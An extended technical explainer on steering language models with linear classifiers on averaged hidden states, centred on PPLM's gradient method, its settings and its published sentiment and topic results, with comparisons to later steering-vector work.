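# Steering a language model with a linear classifier on its averaged hidden states: what such classifiers can and cannot capture

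## Hidden states, attribute classifiers and the argument for steering with them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To do this, it turns each piece it has received into a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state of that piece. These vectors contain information beyond a prediction of the next word, and a very small classifier can often use them to predict whether a film review is favourable or a comment is abusive. An *attribute* is a property of this kind that somebody wants to detect or control, and an *attribute classifier* is a classifier that predicts it from hidden states.

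The same classifier can also be used to make a model write text that has the attribute. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) trained a one-layer classifier on the average of a model's hidden states. While the model generated text, they changed its internal states by following the classifier's gradient, the direction in which the classifier's output rises fastest. They left the model's weights unchanged. Changing a model's internal states during generation to change its output is called *steering*, and their method, PPLM, is the best-known way to steer with an attribute classifier.

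### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector of $d$ numbers for each. In GPT-2 medium, the model of 345 million parameters that Dathathri and colleagues used, $d$ is 1,024. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to them. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, and with some rescaling steps left out, layer $\ell$ computes

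$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

The first addition, attention, is the only step that moves information from one token to another. An attention head computes three shorter vectors from every token's state: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one, divides by a constant, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average the values, maps the average back to $d$ numbers, and adds it to the current token's state. A layer runs many heads in parallel. The second addition comes from a small network, the MLP, which processes each position separately by applying a matrix, a nonlinear function and another matrix.

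The word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about a loan and in one about a river, but after the first few layers the two vectors differ. The hidden state $h_t$ of token $t$ at a given layer is the token's vector in context at that layer. Because each layer only adds to the vector, $h_t$ equals the starting vector plus all the attention and MLP outputs so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Steering the model by adding another vector can therefore seem natural, since that vector enters the sum just as a layer's output does.

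To generate text, the model works forward one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so efficient implementations store them instead of computing them again. The store is the *key-value cache*. Dathathri and colleagues write it as $H_t$, the keys and values of all layers for all positions up to $t$, and summarise a step of generation as

$$(o_{t+1}, H_{t+1}) = \mathrm{LM}(x_t, H_t), \qquad p_{t+1} = \mathrm{softmax}(W o_{t+1}).$$

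Here $x_t$ is the latest token and $o_{t+1}$ is the top layer's output vector. The matrix $W$ turns that vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax exponentiates each number and divides by the total to give the probabilities $p_{t+1}$. The program draws the next token from $p_{t+1}$, appends it, and repeats. Dathathri and colleagues used top-$k$ sampling with $k = 10$, drawing only from the ten most probable tokens at each step. Earlier tokens affect later ones only through $H_t$, which is why PPLM applies its changes to the cache.

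### The classifier

Take a text of $T$ tokens and fix a layer. *Mean pooling* replaces the $T$ hidden states with their average, and the classifier then needs only a weight vector $w$ of length $d$ and a single number $b$:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad s = w\cdot \bar h + b, \qquad p(a \mid x) = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The number $s$ is the *score*, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts into a probability that the text $x$ has the attribute $a$. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 give probabilities of 0.5, 0.73 and 0.95. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled texts until the classifier assigns high probability to the correct labels, while the language model stays fixed. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

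For example, suppose $d = 2$, three tokens have the hidden states (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, 0), and the trained classifier has $w = (1, -0.5)$ and $b = -0.5$. The average hidden state is (2, 1), and its score is $2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$. Scoring the tokens one by one gives −1.5, 0 and 4.5, which also average to 1. With any linear classifier, scoring the average hidden state gives the same result as averaging the tokens' scores.

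PPLM's sentiment classifier uses a softmax instead of the sigmoid, with a weight vector and a constant for each of several classes. With two classes, the two forms are equivalent. It takes the final layer's hidden vectors as input, whereas other work often uses a middle layer. Either way, the classifier is tiny; for one attribute on GPT-2 medium, $w$ and $b$ contain 1,025 numbers in total.

Because the classifier is linear, the gradient of $s$ with respect to $\bar h$ is $w$ for every text. The vector used to measure the attribute is therefore also the steering direction in which a small change to $\bar h$ raises the score fastest.

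Papers on such classifiers report their results in a few standard measures. AUROC measures how well a detector works. It is the probability that a random text with the attribute scores above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Perplexity, the usual automatic proxy for fluency, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to a text's tokens. A lower value means the text is more predictable to that model. The KL divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more, so it can measure how far steering has moved a model from its normal behaviour.

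### Where the idea came from

Using classifiers to detect what a network's representations encode is older than transformers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to 2015, when Köhn and Gupta and colleagues, in separate work, trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system to find out how much syntax it had learned. The word "probe" comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the probes' error rate fell almost without interruption from 99 percent on the raw image to 31 percent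 at the last block they measured. Alain and Bengio took care that their probes never influenced the network.

Two years later, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) deliberately broke that rule in *Under the Hood*. They studied an LSTM, a type of language model that predates the transformer, on sentences where the verb must agree with a distant subject. They trained probes to predict from the model's internal states whether the main verb would be singular or plural. Then they paused the model just after the subject, used the gradient of the probe's error to move the states slightly towards the correct answer, and let the model continue. The share of original test sentences in which the model gave the correct verb form the higher probability rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent, a gain of only three sentences out of 41. On 369 nonsense variants of those sentences, it rose from 70.7 to 75.6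 percent. The method had most of the ingredients of PPLM, which came a year later, but it was applied to a single grammatical choice with the correct answer known beforehand.

PPLM took its name and its probabilistic reasoning from images. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, combined a network that generates pictures with a separate, replaceable classifier that determines what the picture should show. In earlier work by the same group, a generator trained on one collection of photographs produced ballrooms and jail cells, kinds of scene it had not been trained on, once the researchers plugged in a classifier of places. The justification is Bayes' rule. If $p(x)$ is the generator's distribution over outputs and $p(a \mid x)$ the classifier's probability that an output has the attribute, then

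$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x),$$

and one can look for outputs with the attribute by taking small steps that raise both factors. Neither factor is dispensable. With $p(x)$ missing, the search tends to end in what Nguyen and colleagues call "fooling" examples, unrecognisable images to which the classifier nonetheless gives a high probability. Dathathri and colleagues kept the formula, put a pretrained language model in the place of $p(x)$ and the one-layer classifier in the place of $p(a \mid x)$, and so had a controllable text generator for the price of training about a thousand parameters. Retraining a language model for each new attribute was the main alternative at the time.

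### Detectors and steering vectors in 2026

The two uses have since diverged. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that probes have moved from analysis to deployment, and that some now monitor commercial products for misuse. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and their findings informed the monitors on the public versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they add almost no cost, since the monitored model computes its hidden states anyway. The group's best probes made fewer errors than a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their baselines included the mean-pooled linear classifier defined above, but the probe they selected pools differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe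 that reads the activations of all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at once, and suggests it as a first stage before larger classifiers.

For steering, most researchers have dropped the gradient. PPLM computes a fresh one for every token it generates, several times over. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, who count PPLM as an early antecedent, instead ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and added the scaled difference to the hidden states of whatever text the model was processing. A vector made the same way for the topic of weddings raised the share of outputs with wedding-related words from about 2 percent to over 90 at the best layer. In general form the intervention is

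$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

with a fixed vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the advantages over PPLM as lightness and reuse: once computed, $v$ serves for any prompt. Its effect is less constant than the vector itself, since, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, what the addition does to the output depends on the hidden state it lands on and on all the layers after it.

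Two common choices for $v$ are the *mean difference*, which is the average hidden state of texts with the attribute minus that of texts without it, and the weight vector $w$ of a trained linear classifier. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses both, computing each from only 50 positive and 50 negative samples. Steering with $w$ keeps PPLM's central assumption, that a direction good for detecting an attribute is good for producing it, but drops the rest of the method. Findings about how well the classifier controls generation are therefore relevant to much current practice, even where PPLM itself is no longer used.

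### The argument in five premises

Dathathri and colleagues present a method and its results rather than a step-by-step argument. But for the method to work for the reason they give, something like the following must be true of the attribute, the model and the training texts.

1. **The attribute is linearly readable.** Some direction in the space of hidden states separates texts that have the attribute from texts that lack it, so that a weighted sum of the coordinates is enough to tell them apart.
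2. **The average preserves it.** Whatever the individual hidden states carry about the attribute survives when mean pooling collapses a whole text, its word order and its length into one vector.
3. **The classifier learned the attribute and not a correlate.** Training rewards any $w$ that sorts the training texts correctly. The premise is that the $w$ it found follows the sentiment of film reviews, say, and not some habit of vocabulary or subject matter that goes with favourable ones. PPLM puts weight on this, because its sentiment classifier learned from film reviews and then steered texts that began with "The potato" or "The country".
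4. **The direction that detects the attribute also changes it.** When the hidden states move so as to raise the score, the layers and tokens that come after respond by producing text with more of the attribute.
5. **A high score means the text has the attribute.** This must hold for the texts that steering produces, which may look unlike anything in the training set.

If all five premises hold, raising the score yields text with the attribute, and the classifier works as a controller. Each premise can fail separately. A monitor like the one on Gemini doesn't need the fourth, because it changes nothing in the model, and it needs the fifth mainly for texts that people wrote for their own purposes. Steering requires a stronger form of the fifth premise, because it pushes every text towards a high score before anyone checks whether the score still reflects the attribute.

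## How the classifier's gradient changes the next token

Bayes' rule sets PPLM's goal, and taking logarithms turns that goal into a sum:

$$\log p(x \mid a) = \log p(x) + \log p(a \mid x) - \log p(a).$$

The last term is the same for every text, so only the first two matter. An exact method would apply the rule to every candidate for the next token. The classifier can score a candidate only after the model has processed it, so with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each new token would need about fifty thousand passes through the network. PPLM avoids this search by using a gradient to compute how a small change to the model's internal states would alter the two terms. It then makes that change and has the model predict the next token again.

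### One token, step by step

Suppose the text so far is "The potato" and the target is positive sentiment. PPLM starts each step with an edit $\Delta H_t$ that is all zeros and has the same shape as the key-value cache $H_t$. It then does the following:

1. The model processes the latest token with the edited cache $H_t + \Delta H_t$ and outputs a distribution $\tilde p$ over the next token.
2. The program averages the embeddings (starting vectors) of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by $\tilde p$, and runs this blend through the model as if it were the next token. The classifier scores the average of the blend's final hidden state and those of the tokens already written.
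3. A backward pass computes $G$, the gradient of the classifier's log-probability with respect to $\Delta H_t$.
4. The program moves $\Delta H_t$ along that gradient:

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha \, \frac{G}{\lVert G \rVert^{\gamma}}.$$

5. It repeats steps 1 to 4; Dathathri and colleagues used 3 to 10 rounds.
6. The model processes the latest token once more with the final edited cache. The program mixes the resulting distribution with the unedited one and draws the next token from the mixture.

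Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the update depends on the length of the gradient.

PPLM edits the cached keys and values because those edits keep affecting later predictions. A change to the latest token's final hidden state would directly affect only one prediction, and could influence later ones only through the sampled token. A change to a cached key alters how much attention later tokens give to that position, and a change to a cached value alters what they receive from it. The text stays the same, but the model continues as it might have after a slightly different text. Dathathri and colleagues describe the edits as gradual reinterpretations of the past. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, each storing a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, so PPLM can edit 49,152 numbers for every token.

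In Uber's *run_pplm.py* (2019), the script released with the method, the edits also accumulate because the edited cache from one token becomes the starting cache for the next. The script computes the unedited distribution in a separate pass over the whole text so far, without the edited cache.

### Why a blend stands in for the next token

The classifier's gradient is useful only if the classifier's input includes the next token, because the tokens already written are fixed. The next token has not been chosen yet, and sampling it would not give a useful derivative, because a small change in the probabilities either leaves the sampled token the same or replaces it with a different one.

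Two standard workarounds exist. REINFORCE estimates the gradient from random draws, and the Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the draw with a smooth, noisy approximation. Dathathri and colleagues expected both to slow convergence and used the expected embedding instead,

$$\bar e = \sum_v \tilde p(v)\, E_v,$$

where $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. It changes smoothly with $\tilde p$, so the gradient can pass through it.

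Using an average embedding introduces a bias, which they acknowledge. Because a transformer is nonlinear, its hidden state for an average embedding is not the average of its hidden states for the separate words. If $\tilde p$ is split evenly between "delicious" and "disgusting", $\bar e$ lies halfway between their embeddings, where there may be no word, and the classifier's score for it needn't be close to the mean of the two words' scores. The bias almost disappears when one token has nearly all the probability.

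The method is also short-sighted. It looks one token ahead, so a classifier trained on whole sentences has to judge fragments.

### The gradient at the pooled layer

For a two-class linear classifier, the gradient at the layer where it takes its input needs only the chain rule. With $p = \sigma(s)$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the score $s$ is $1-p$. The score changes with the pooled vector $\bar h$ at the rate $w$, and $\bar h$ changes with each hidden state $h_t$ at the rate $1/T$. Multiplying the three gives

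$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h_t} = \frac{(1-p)\, w}{T}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the position $t$, because mean pooling removes any information about which token matters. The word "delicious" and the comma after it therefore receive the same gradient.

The gradient's length depends on the text as a whole. If the classifier gives a text a probability of 0.2 and its weight vector has $\lVert w \rVert = 2$, the gradient at each position has length $0.8 \times 2 / 20 = 0.08$ when the text has 20 tokens, and 0.008 when it has 200. The gradient also shrinks as the classifier's probability rises. At $p = 0.99$ and 20 tokens, its length is 0.001.

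The constant direction is a property of the two-class case. PPLM's sentiment classifier has five classes, each with its own weight vector $w_c$, and for a target class $a$ the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial h_t} = \frac{1}{T}\Big(w_a - \sum_c p_c w_c\Big).$$

This gradient is still identical at every position, but its direction now depends on the current class probabilities. If the classifier assigns most of the probability to the very negative class, the update mostly moves away from that class. If the probability is split between positive and very positive, the update mostly separates those two classes.

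### What normalization changes

Dividing by $\lVert G \rVert^{\gamma}$ in the update removes most of this dependence on length and confidence. With $\gamma = 1$, which PPLM uses for classifiers, the factors $1-p$ and $1/T$ cancel, and every update has length $\alpha$, whether the gradient's length is 0.08, 0.008 or 0.001.

Normalizing the gradient is useful for long texts because steering would otherwise fade as the text grew. It is a drawback when the text already has the attribute, because the program takes as full a step at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.2$, and only the fluency penalty can limit the change. Without normalization, the classifier's influence would weaken as $p$ approached 1.

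However, normalizing the step does not restore its effect on the score. Suppose an update moves the hidden state of a single position by 0.1 along $w$. The pooled vector moves by $0.1/T$, so the score rises by 0.01 at 20 tokens and by 0.001 at 200. If every position moved by 0.1, the score would rise by 0.2 at either length. The number of positions that can move therefore matters, and the released code specifies it.

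### Which states receive a gradient

In step 2, the classifier averages the hidden states of the whole text, but Uber's script treats all of them except the blend's as constants. The earlier tokens' states come from the clean pass, which the edits do not affect. The script computes the latest token's state from the edited cache but then detaches it, so no gradient flows back through it. The model processes the blend with a clean cache too, so the edits can affect the blend's hidden state only by changing $\tilde p$.

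The classifier's gradient thus has a single path back to the cache. It starts from the blend's final hidden state $h_T$, passes down through all the layers to $\bar e$, from there to the next-token probabilities, and then through the model a second time to the keys and values. In symbols,

$$\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid x) = J^{\top}\, \frac{(1-p)\, w}{T}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial \Delta H}.$$

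The matrix $J$ describes how the blend's final state changes with each number in the cache. It depends on the words so far, the heads' attention patterns and the current $\tilde p$, so it differs for every token and every round. Even a two-class classifier with one fixed $w$ therefore produces a different cache edit each time.

The step through the softmax has the most readable effect. Call the number that the model gives a token before the softmax its logit $z_v$, and let $g_v$ be the dot product of that token's embedding with the gradient at $\bar e$, a first-order estimate of how much the token would help. Then

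$$\frac{\partial \log p(a \mid x)}{\partial z_v} = \tilde p(v)\,\big(g_v - \bar g\big), \qquad \bar g = \sum_u \tilde p(u)\, g_u.$$

Suppose the text is "The soup was" and only three continuations are possible: "cold" with probability 0.6 and $g = -1$, "delicious" with 0.3 and $g = 2$, and "exquisite" with 0.1 and $g = 2$. The average $\bar g$ is 0.2, and the gradients on the three logits are −0.72, 0.54 and 0.18. "Delicious" and "exquisite" would help equally, but "delicious" gets three times the push because it was three times as likely. A word with almost no probability gets almost no push, however much it would help. This favours fluent text but makes PPLM slow to introduce an attribute when none of the likely continuations has it.

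The program then changes the update's direction again by normalizing each layer's part of the gradient separately. A layer whose cache barely affects the score therefore takes as long a step as one whose cache affects it a great deal. For example, if the gradient has length 0.1 in one layer and 0.001 in another, both caches move a distance $\alpha$. The combined update still raises the score if the steps are small enough, but it no longer follows the steepest direction.

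This weakens the link between PPLM and the fourth premise, that the direction which detects an attribute also changes it. PPLM uses $w$ to score a possible next token, and the model's derivatives determine which cache edit makes a higher-scoring token more likely. It never adds $w$ to a hidden state. If the text becomes more positive, that shows the classifier can pick suitable words from among the plausible ones, but not whether moving a hidden state along $w$ would have the same effect.

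### Word lists in place of a classifier

PPLM has a second kind of attribute model, which needs no training. For a topic such as science or the military, the user supplies a list $B$ of words, and the attribute's log-probability is simply

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{v \in B} \tilde p(v).$$

The expression depends directly on the next-token distribution, so it needs no blend, pooling or weight vector. The rest of the procedure stays the same. The edits go to the cache, so they affect other words as well as the listed ones. In a science sample by Dathathri and colleagues, "question" and "philosophers" come before "laws", the first listed word to appear.

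The formula favors common words. If $P$ is the total probability of the list, the gradient on the logit of a listed word is $\tilde p(v)(1-P)/P$, which is proportional to the word's current probability. A word that is 18 times as likely as another gets a gradient 18 times as large, though both count equally as evidence of the topic. ICLR Blog Track's *PPLM Revisited* (2022), a reproduction of the method, observed this effect with a list of machine-learning terms, where the texts drifted towards "feature" and "dataset". To test the explanation, it then used a list of "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the output was about sport. Giving the rarer words larger weights inside the sum moved the texts back towards technical subjects.

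A topic word should appear only occasionally, so Dathathri and colleagues changed the normalization for word lists. They divide the gradient by the largest gradient norm so far, raised to the power $\gamma = 1.5$, instead of using the current norm. If the largest norm has been 0.08 and the current one is 0.008, the step is a tenth as long as it was at the peak. With the current norm and the same exponent, the step would be about three times longer than at the peak.

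The script differs from what a user might assume in two ways. It drops every listed word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Also, the paper limits word-list edits to the five most recent tokens, but the script's mask, as written, covers the first five positions. The cached values in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* have token positions along the masked axis, so reversed order does not explain the discrepancy. Classifier steering edits the whole cache, so this error does not affect it.

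### What keeps the text fluent

So far the update uses only $p(a \mid x)$. Dathathri and colleagues warn that, left unchecked, such updates quickly lead to fooling examples like those Nguyen and colleagues found with images. Two methods bring back $p(x)$.

One is a penalty on the KL divergence between the edited and the original next-token distributions, with a weight of 0.01. The script adds it to the classifier's loss before the backward pass and computes it as $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\Vert\, p)$, with the edited distribution first. In this order, the penalty is much larger for making an unlikely token likely than for making a likely token unlikely. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, and rescaling the others in proportion, gives a divergence of 2.76, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.001 gives only 0.69.

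Even with a weight of 0.01, the penalty can outweigh the classifier's effect on the loss, which is also small. Promoting the unlikely token in the example adds 0.028 to the loss. If doing so moved the blend's final state by one unit along $w$, the log-probability from the classifier in the earlier example would rise by about 0.08 at 20 tokens, more than enough to offset the penalty. At 200 tokens it would rise by only 0.008, which is not enough. The classifier's gradient has a factor of $1/T$ that the penalty's gradient lacks. The program normalizes the sum of the two gradients, which leaves their ratio unchanged, so other things being equal, the penalty counts ten times as much against the classifier at 200 tokens as at 20.

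The other device acts after the last update. The program draws the next token from a geometric mean of the two distributions,

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{\beta}\, \tilde p^{\,g}\, p^{\,1-g},$$

where $\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to one and the exponent $g$ lies between 0.8 and 0.95. At $g = 1$ the edited model alone decides, and at $g = 0$ the original does. The effect is moderate. A token that the edits have raised from 0.001 to 0.2 enters the mixture with a weight of 0.118 at $g = 0.9$, and of 0.069 at $g = 0.8$, before rescaling. Unlike the KL penalty, this step leaves the cache alone, so it influences later tokens only through the word that the program draws.

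Dathathri and colleagues give these settings for their main experiments:

| Setting | Topic word lists | Sentiment classifier | Toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per token | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Step size $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Normalization exponent $\gamma$ | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| KL weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fusion exponent $g$ | 0.9 (religion: 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Samples per batch | 10 | 10 | 1 |

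With $\gamma = 1$, the step size and the number of updates together limit how far steering can move the cache for each generated token. Ten updates of 0.03 move each layer's cache by at most 0.3. The example command in Uber's script uses thirty updates of 0.01, which give the same limit. The limit applies to each token separately, but the edits carry over to the next token.

Both safeguards fail when the step is too large. With the science list and the opening "The potato", a step size of 0.01 gave a readable passage about nutrition research, while 0.1 gave the word "experiment" over and over. One remedy is to stop editing after the first 20 tokens. The script does this by setting the step size to zero, but the earlier edits stay in the cache and continue to affect later tokens. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) found a similar threshold when they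 applied PPLM to a dialogue model, whose replies stopped being fluent once the step size and the number of updates were both high.

Tuning these settings by perplexity alone is risky. The ICLR Blog Track reproduction tried 400 random combinations of settings with word lists and found that larger step sizes and larger values of $g$ came with lower perplexity but more repetition. This is probably because a word repeated many times is easy to predict. Settings also transfer poorly between versions of the code. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn in their repository's notes that its main folder contains a different GPT-2 model and classifier from those in the paper, and that the best parameters differ by roughly a factor of five.

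### Choosing among finished samples

PPLM also uses the classifier to choose among finished continuations. It generates several from the same opening, discards the repetitive ones, and keeps those with the highest log-probability under the attribute model. The repetition filter averages the shares of distinct words, word pairs and word triples in a passage and drops the passage if the average is below a threshold, 0.85 for word lists and 0.9 for sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues kept the best of each batch of ten for sentiment, but for toxicity they generated one sample and did no ranking.

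Ranking requires no gradient and also works with an unmodified model, so a fair test of steering has to separate the effect of ranking from that of the gradient updates. Ranking steered samples also uses the same classifier twice. If the classifier has a weakness, such as giving a high score to any text about awards, the updates push samples towards that topic and the ranking then selects the samples that reached it. Uber's script computes the classifier's loss for each sample but discards it at the end, so running the script unmodified gives PPLM without ranking.

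### Adding a fixed vector instead

The later practice of adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden states avoids nearly all of this computation. For one token and ten updates, the script needs a clean pass over the whole text, 21 single-token forward passes and ten backward passes. *GeDi* (2020), which introduced a faster way to guide generation with a classifier, reports 3.116 seconds per token for PPLM on GPT-2 XL and 0.060 for the plain model, a factor of 52. Madotto and colleagues report as much as 148.5 seconds per token for PPLM in dialogue, on a single older graphics card, and 0.123 for small modules trained to imitate its output. They drew ten candidate replies each time, which may explain part of the difference between the two PPLM figures. Adding a vector at one layer of GPT-2 medium takes 1,024 additions per token, so generation should be almost as fast as with the plain model.

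The effect differs as well, and most clearly at the final layer, where PPLM's classifier takes its input. The logits there are $W o_{t+1}$. Adding $\alpha w$ to the hidden state gives

$$W(o_{t+1} + \alpha w) = W o_{t+1} + \alpha W w,$$

and $\alpha W w$ is the same list of numbers for every text. Each token's probability is multiplied by a fixed factor, $e^{\alpha W_v \cdot w}$ with $W_v$ the token's row of $W$, and then rescaled. With $\alpha = 2$ and $W_v \cdot w = 0.5$, the factor is 2.7, whether the text so far is "The film was" or "The film was not". Steering with the classifier's own weight vector, at the classifier's own layer, is therefore a weighted word list. PPLM can in principle treat the two openings differently, because the classifier scores the blend's hidden state after the model has processed it in context.

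A fixed vector can do more when it is added at a middle layer. The layers above transform the shifted states and compute their keys and values from them, so the addition indirectly changes the cache and affects later tokens. But the vector stays the same whether or not the text already has the attribute, and no gradient through the model adapts it to the context.

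## What the original experiments and later comparisons measured

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on GPT-2 medium, using trained classifiers for sentiment, clickbait and toxicity and word lists for seven topics. To separate the effect of the gradient from that of ranking finished samples, they ran four versions of the model: unmodified, with ranking only, with the gradient only, and with both. The ranking step also filtered out repetitive samples.

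### Sentiment, with and without the gradient

The sentiment classifier learned from SST-5, a collection of film-review sentences with five labels from very negative to very positive. Each version of the model then continued 15 openings, such as "The lake", "The pizza" and "The year is 1910.", three times for each of two targets, very positive and very negative. That makes 45 texts per target and version. Judges saw two texts from different versions side by side, without knowing their origin, and chose the one that better showed the target sentiment, or "both" or "neither". Three judges assessed each pair and the majority decided. They also rated the fluency of each text from 1 to 5. As a check, a separate classifier, trained on IMDb film reviews, assessed the same texts. The averages over the two targets were:

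| | Unmodified | Ranking only | Gradient only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target sentiment, judges (%) | 19.3 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 73.7 |
| Target sentiment, separate classifier (%) | 52.2 | 62.2 | 64.4 | 78.8 |
| Fluency, judges (1–5) | 3.54 | 3.65 | 2.79 | 3.29 |
| Perplexity | 42.1 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 46.6 |

According to the judges, picking the best of ten ordinary samples worked about as well as steering a single one and kept the text fluent. With the slowdown that *GeDi* reports, a user could rank about fifty ordinary samples in the time PPLM needs for one steered text. Dathathri and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of samples, not equal computing time, so their results don't show whether gradient steering is worth using when a user could rank about fifty samples instead.

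The gradient contributed something that ranking ten samples could not. Ranking added 22 points to the unmodified model and 34 to the steered one. Steering plausibly makes the samples vary more, with some strongly positive or negative and others garbled, so ranking and filtering them makes more difference. The fluency scores are consistent with this, falling from 3.54 to 2.79 with the gradient alone and recovering to 3.29 when the program could discard samples.

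Perplexity missed the damage completely. The gradient-only texts had the lowest perplexity of the four versions and the worst fluency rating.

The separate classifier ranked the versions in nearly the same order as the judges did, but with smaller gaps. It has to label every text positive or negative, so it will give many neutral texts the target label by chance. The judges could answer "neither", which is probably why the unmodified model scored 52.2 percent with the classifier and 19.3 percent with the judges.

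### Where the gradient helped

The averages hide a large difference between the two sentiments. The supplement to the paper lists them separately and adds a third attribute, clickbait, for which Dathathri and colleagues trained another one-layer classifier. The judges' percentages were:

| Target | Unmodified | Ranking only | Gradient only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.7 | 28.1 | 41.5 | 74.8 |
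| Negative | 34.8 | 54.8 | 37.8 | 72.6 |
| Clickbait | 36.3 | 48.9 | 33.3 | 60.7 |

Each version took part in three of the six possible pairings, so each count below is out of 135 majority verdicts. The gradient alone raised the number of favourable verdicts from 5 to 56 for positive sentiment and from 47 to 51 for negative sentiment, but lowered it from 49 to 45 for clickbait. Differences of four verdicts are well within chance, so the gradient alone had a clear effect only on positive sentiment.

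The gradient had a larger effect when added to ranking, raising the negative score by 18 points and the clickbait score by 12. This again suggests that the updates improved some texts and made others worse, and that these effects roughly cancelled out until ranking removed the bad texts.

Steered text sometimes reached the target sentiment but left the original subject. When Dathathri and colleagues steered the continuation of "The food is awful" towards positive sentiment, the model stopped discussing the food and praised a rock musical. The text is positive, but it would not satisfy a user who wanted a kinder remark about the meal.

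### Comparisons with other methods

Dathathri and colleagues also applied Bayes' rule more directly. For each candidate token, they multiplied the model's probability by the classifier's probability for the text with that token added, then sampled from the top five. This reweighting had no measurable effect. It scored 18.9 percent with the judges, against 61.1 for full PPLM in the same round, and 52.2 percent with the separate classifier, the same as the unmodified model. One reason is that a single token barely changes an average over the whole text.

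The comparison favours PPLM in two ways, though. Full PPLM used ranking, which the reweighting lacked. PPLM also normalizes its gradient and takes ten steps of fixed length, however little the classifier's output changes, while the reweighting used the classifier's small differences without amplifying them. *GeDi* later raised its own classifier's probability to the 30th power before multiplying, and got strong control that way. The reweighting may therefore have failed because it was too weak, and a much larger exponent might have made even the mean-pooled classifier effective.

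Two of the methods compared with PPLM trained a whole language model for control. CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, was trained to follow codes for the kind of text wanted, including the rating of a review. It scored 76.7 percent against PPLM's 70.0 percent, a difference of two texts out of 30. The other was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for positive sentiment with human feedback. On the positive target, its score was 13.3 percent according to the main text and 26.7 percent according to the supplement, compared with 84.4 percent for PPLM.

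Full PPLM scored from 61.1 to 73.7 percent on the two sentiments combined, depending on the round, so small differences between scores from different rounds mean little.

### Topics, which had no trained classifier

PPLM's topic results, often the most impressive ones in descriptions of the method, come from word lists rather than a classifier of hidden states. The seven topics were science, religion, politics, space, computers, law and the military. Dathathri and colleagues generated 420 texts with each version of the model from 20 neutral openings such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on".

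The judges rated the unmodified model's output as on topic 11.1 percent of the time. Ranking raised this to 15.8 percent, the gradient alone to 46.9 percent, and both together to 51.7 percent. (The paper's text swaps the first two figures, but its table and caption give them in the order used here.) Fluency fell only from 3.60 to 3.39 with the gradient alone.

So the gradient produced nearly all of the effect for topics, whereas for sentiment ranking was as effective as the gradient. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the plain model produces the attribute without steering. Ranking can only choose among the continuations the model has generated, and a batch of ten ordinary continuations is quite likely to contain a negative one but may contain nothing about religion.

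With both devices in use, results by topic ranged from 27.2 percent for the military to 69.4 percent for politics. A much cruder method, which multiplied the probability of every listed word by eleven and used no gradient, also did fairly well, with 35.7 percent against 47.8 percent for full PPLM in the same round. Its texts were more repetitive, with 29 percent of their words distinct, compared with 36 percent in PPLM's texts.

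A word list can also match text that is off topic. When the model was steered towards space from the opening "The pizza", with a larger step size than usual, it wrote about a restaurant with plenty of "seating space". The word "space" was on the list, but the text had nothing to do with astronomy.

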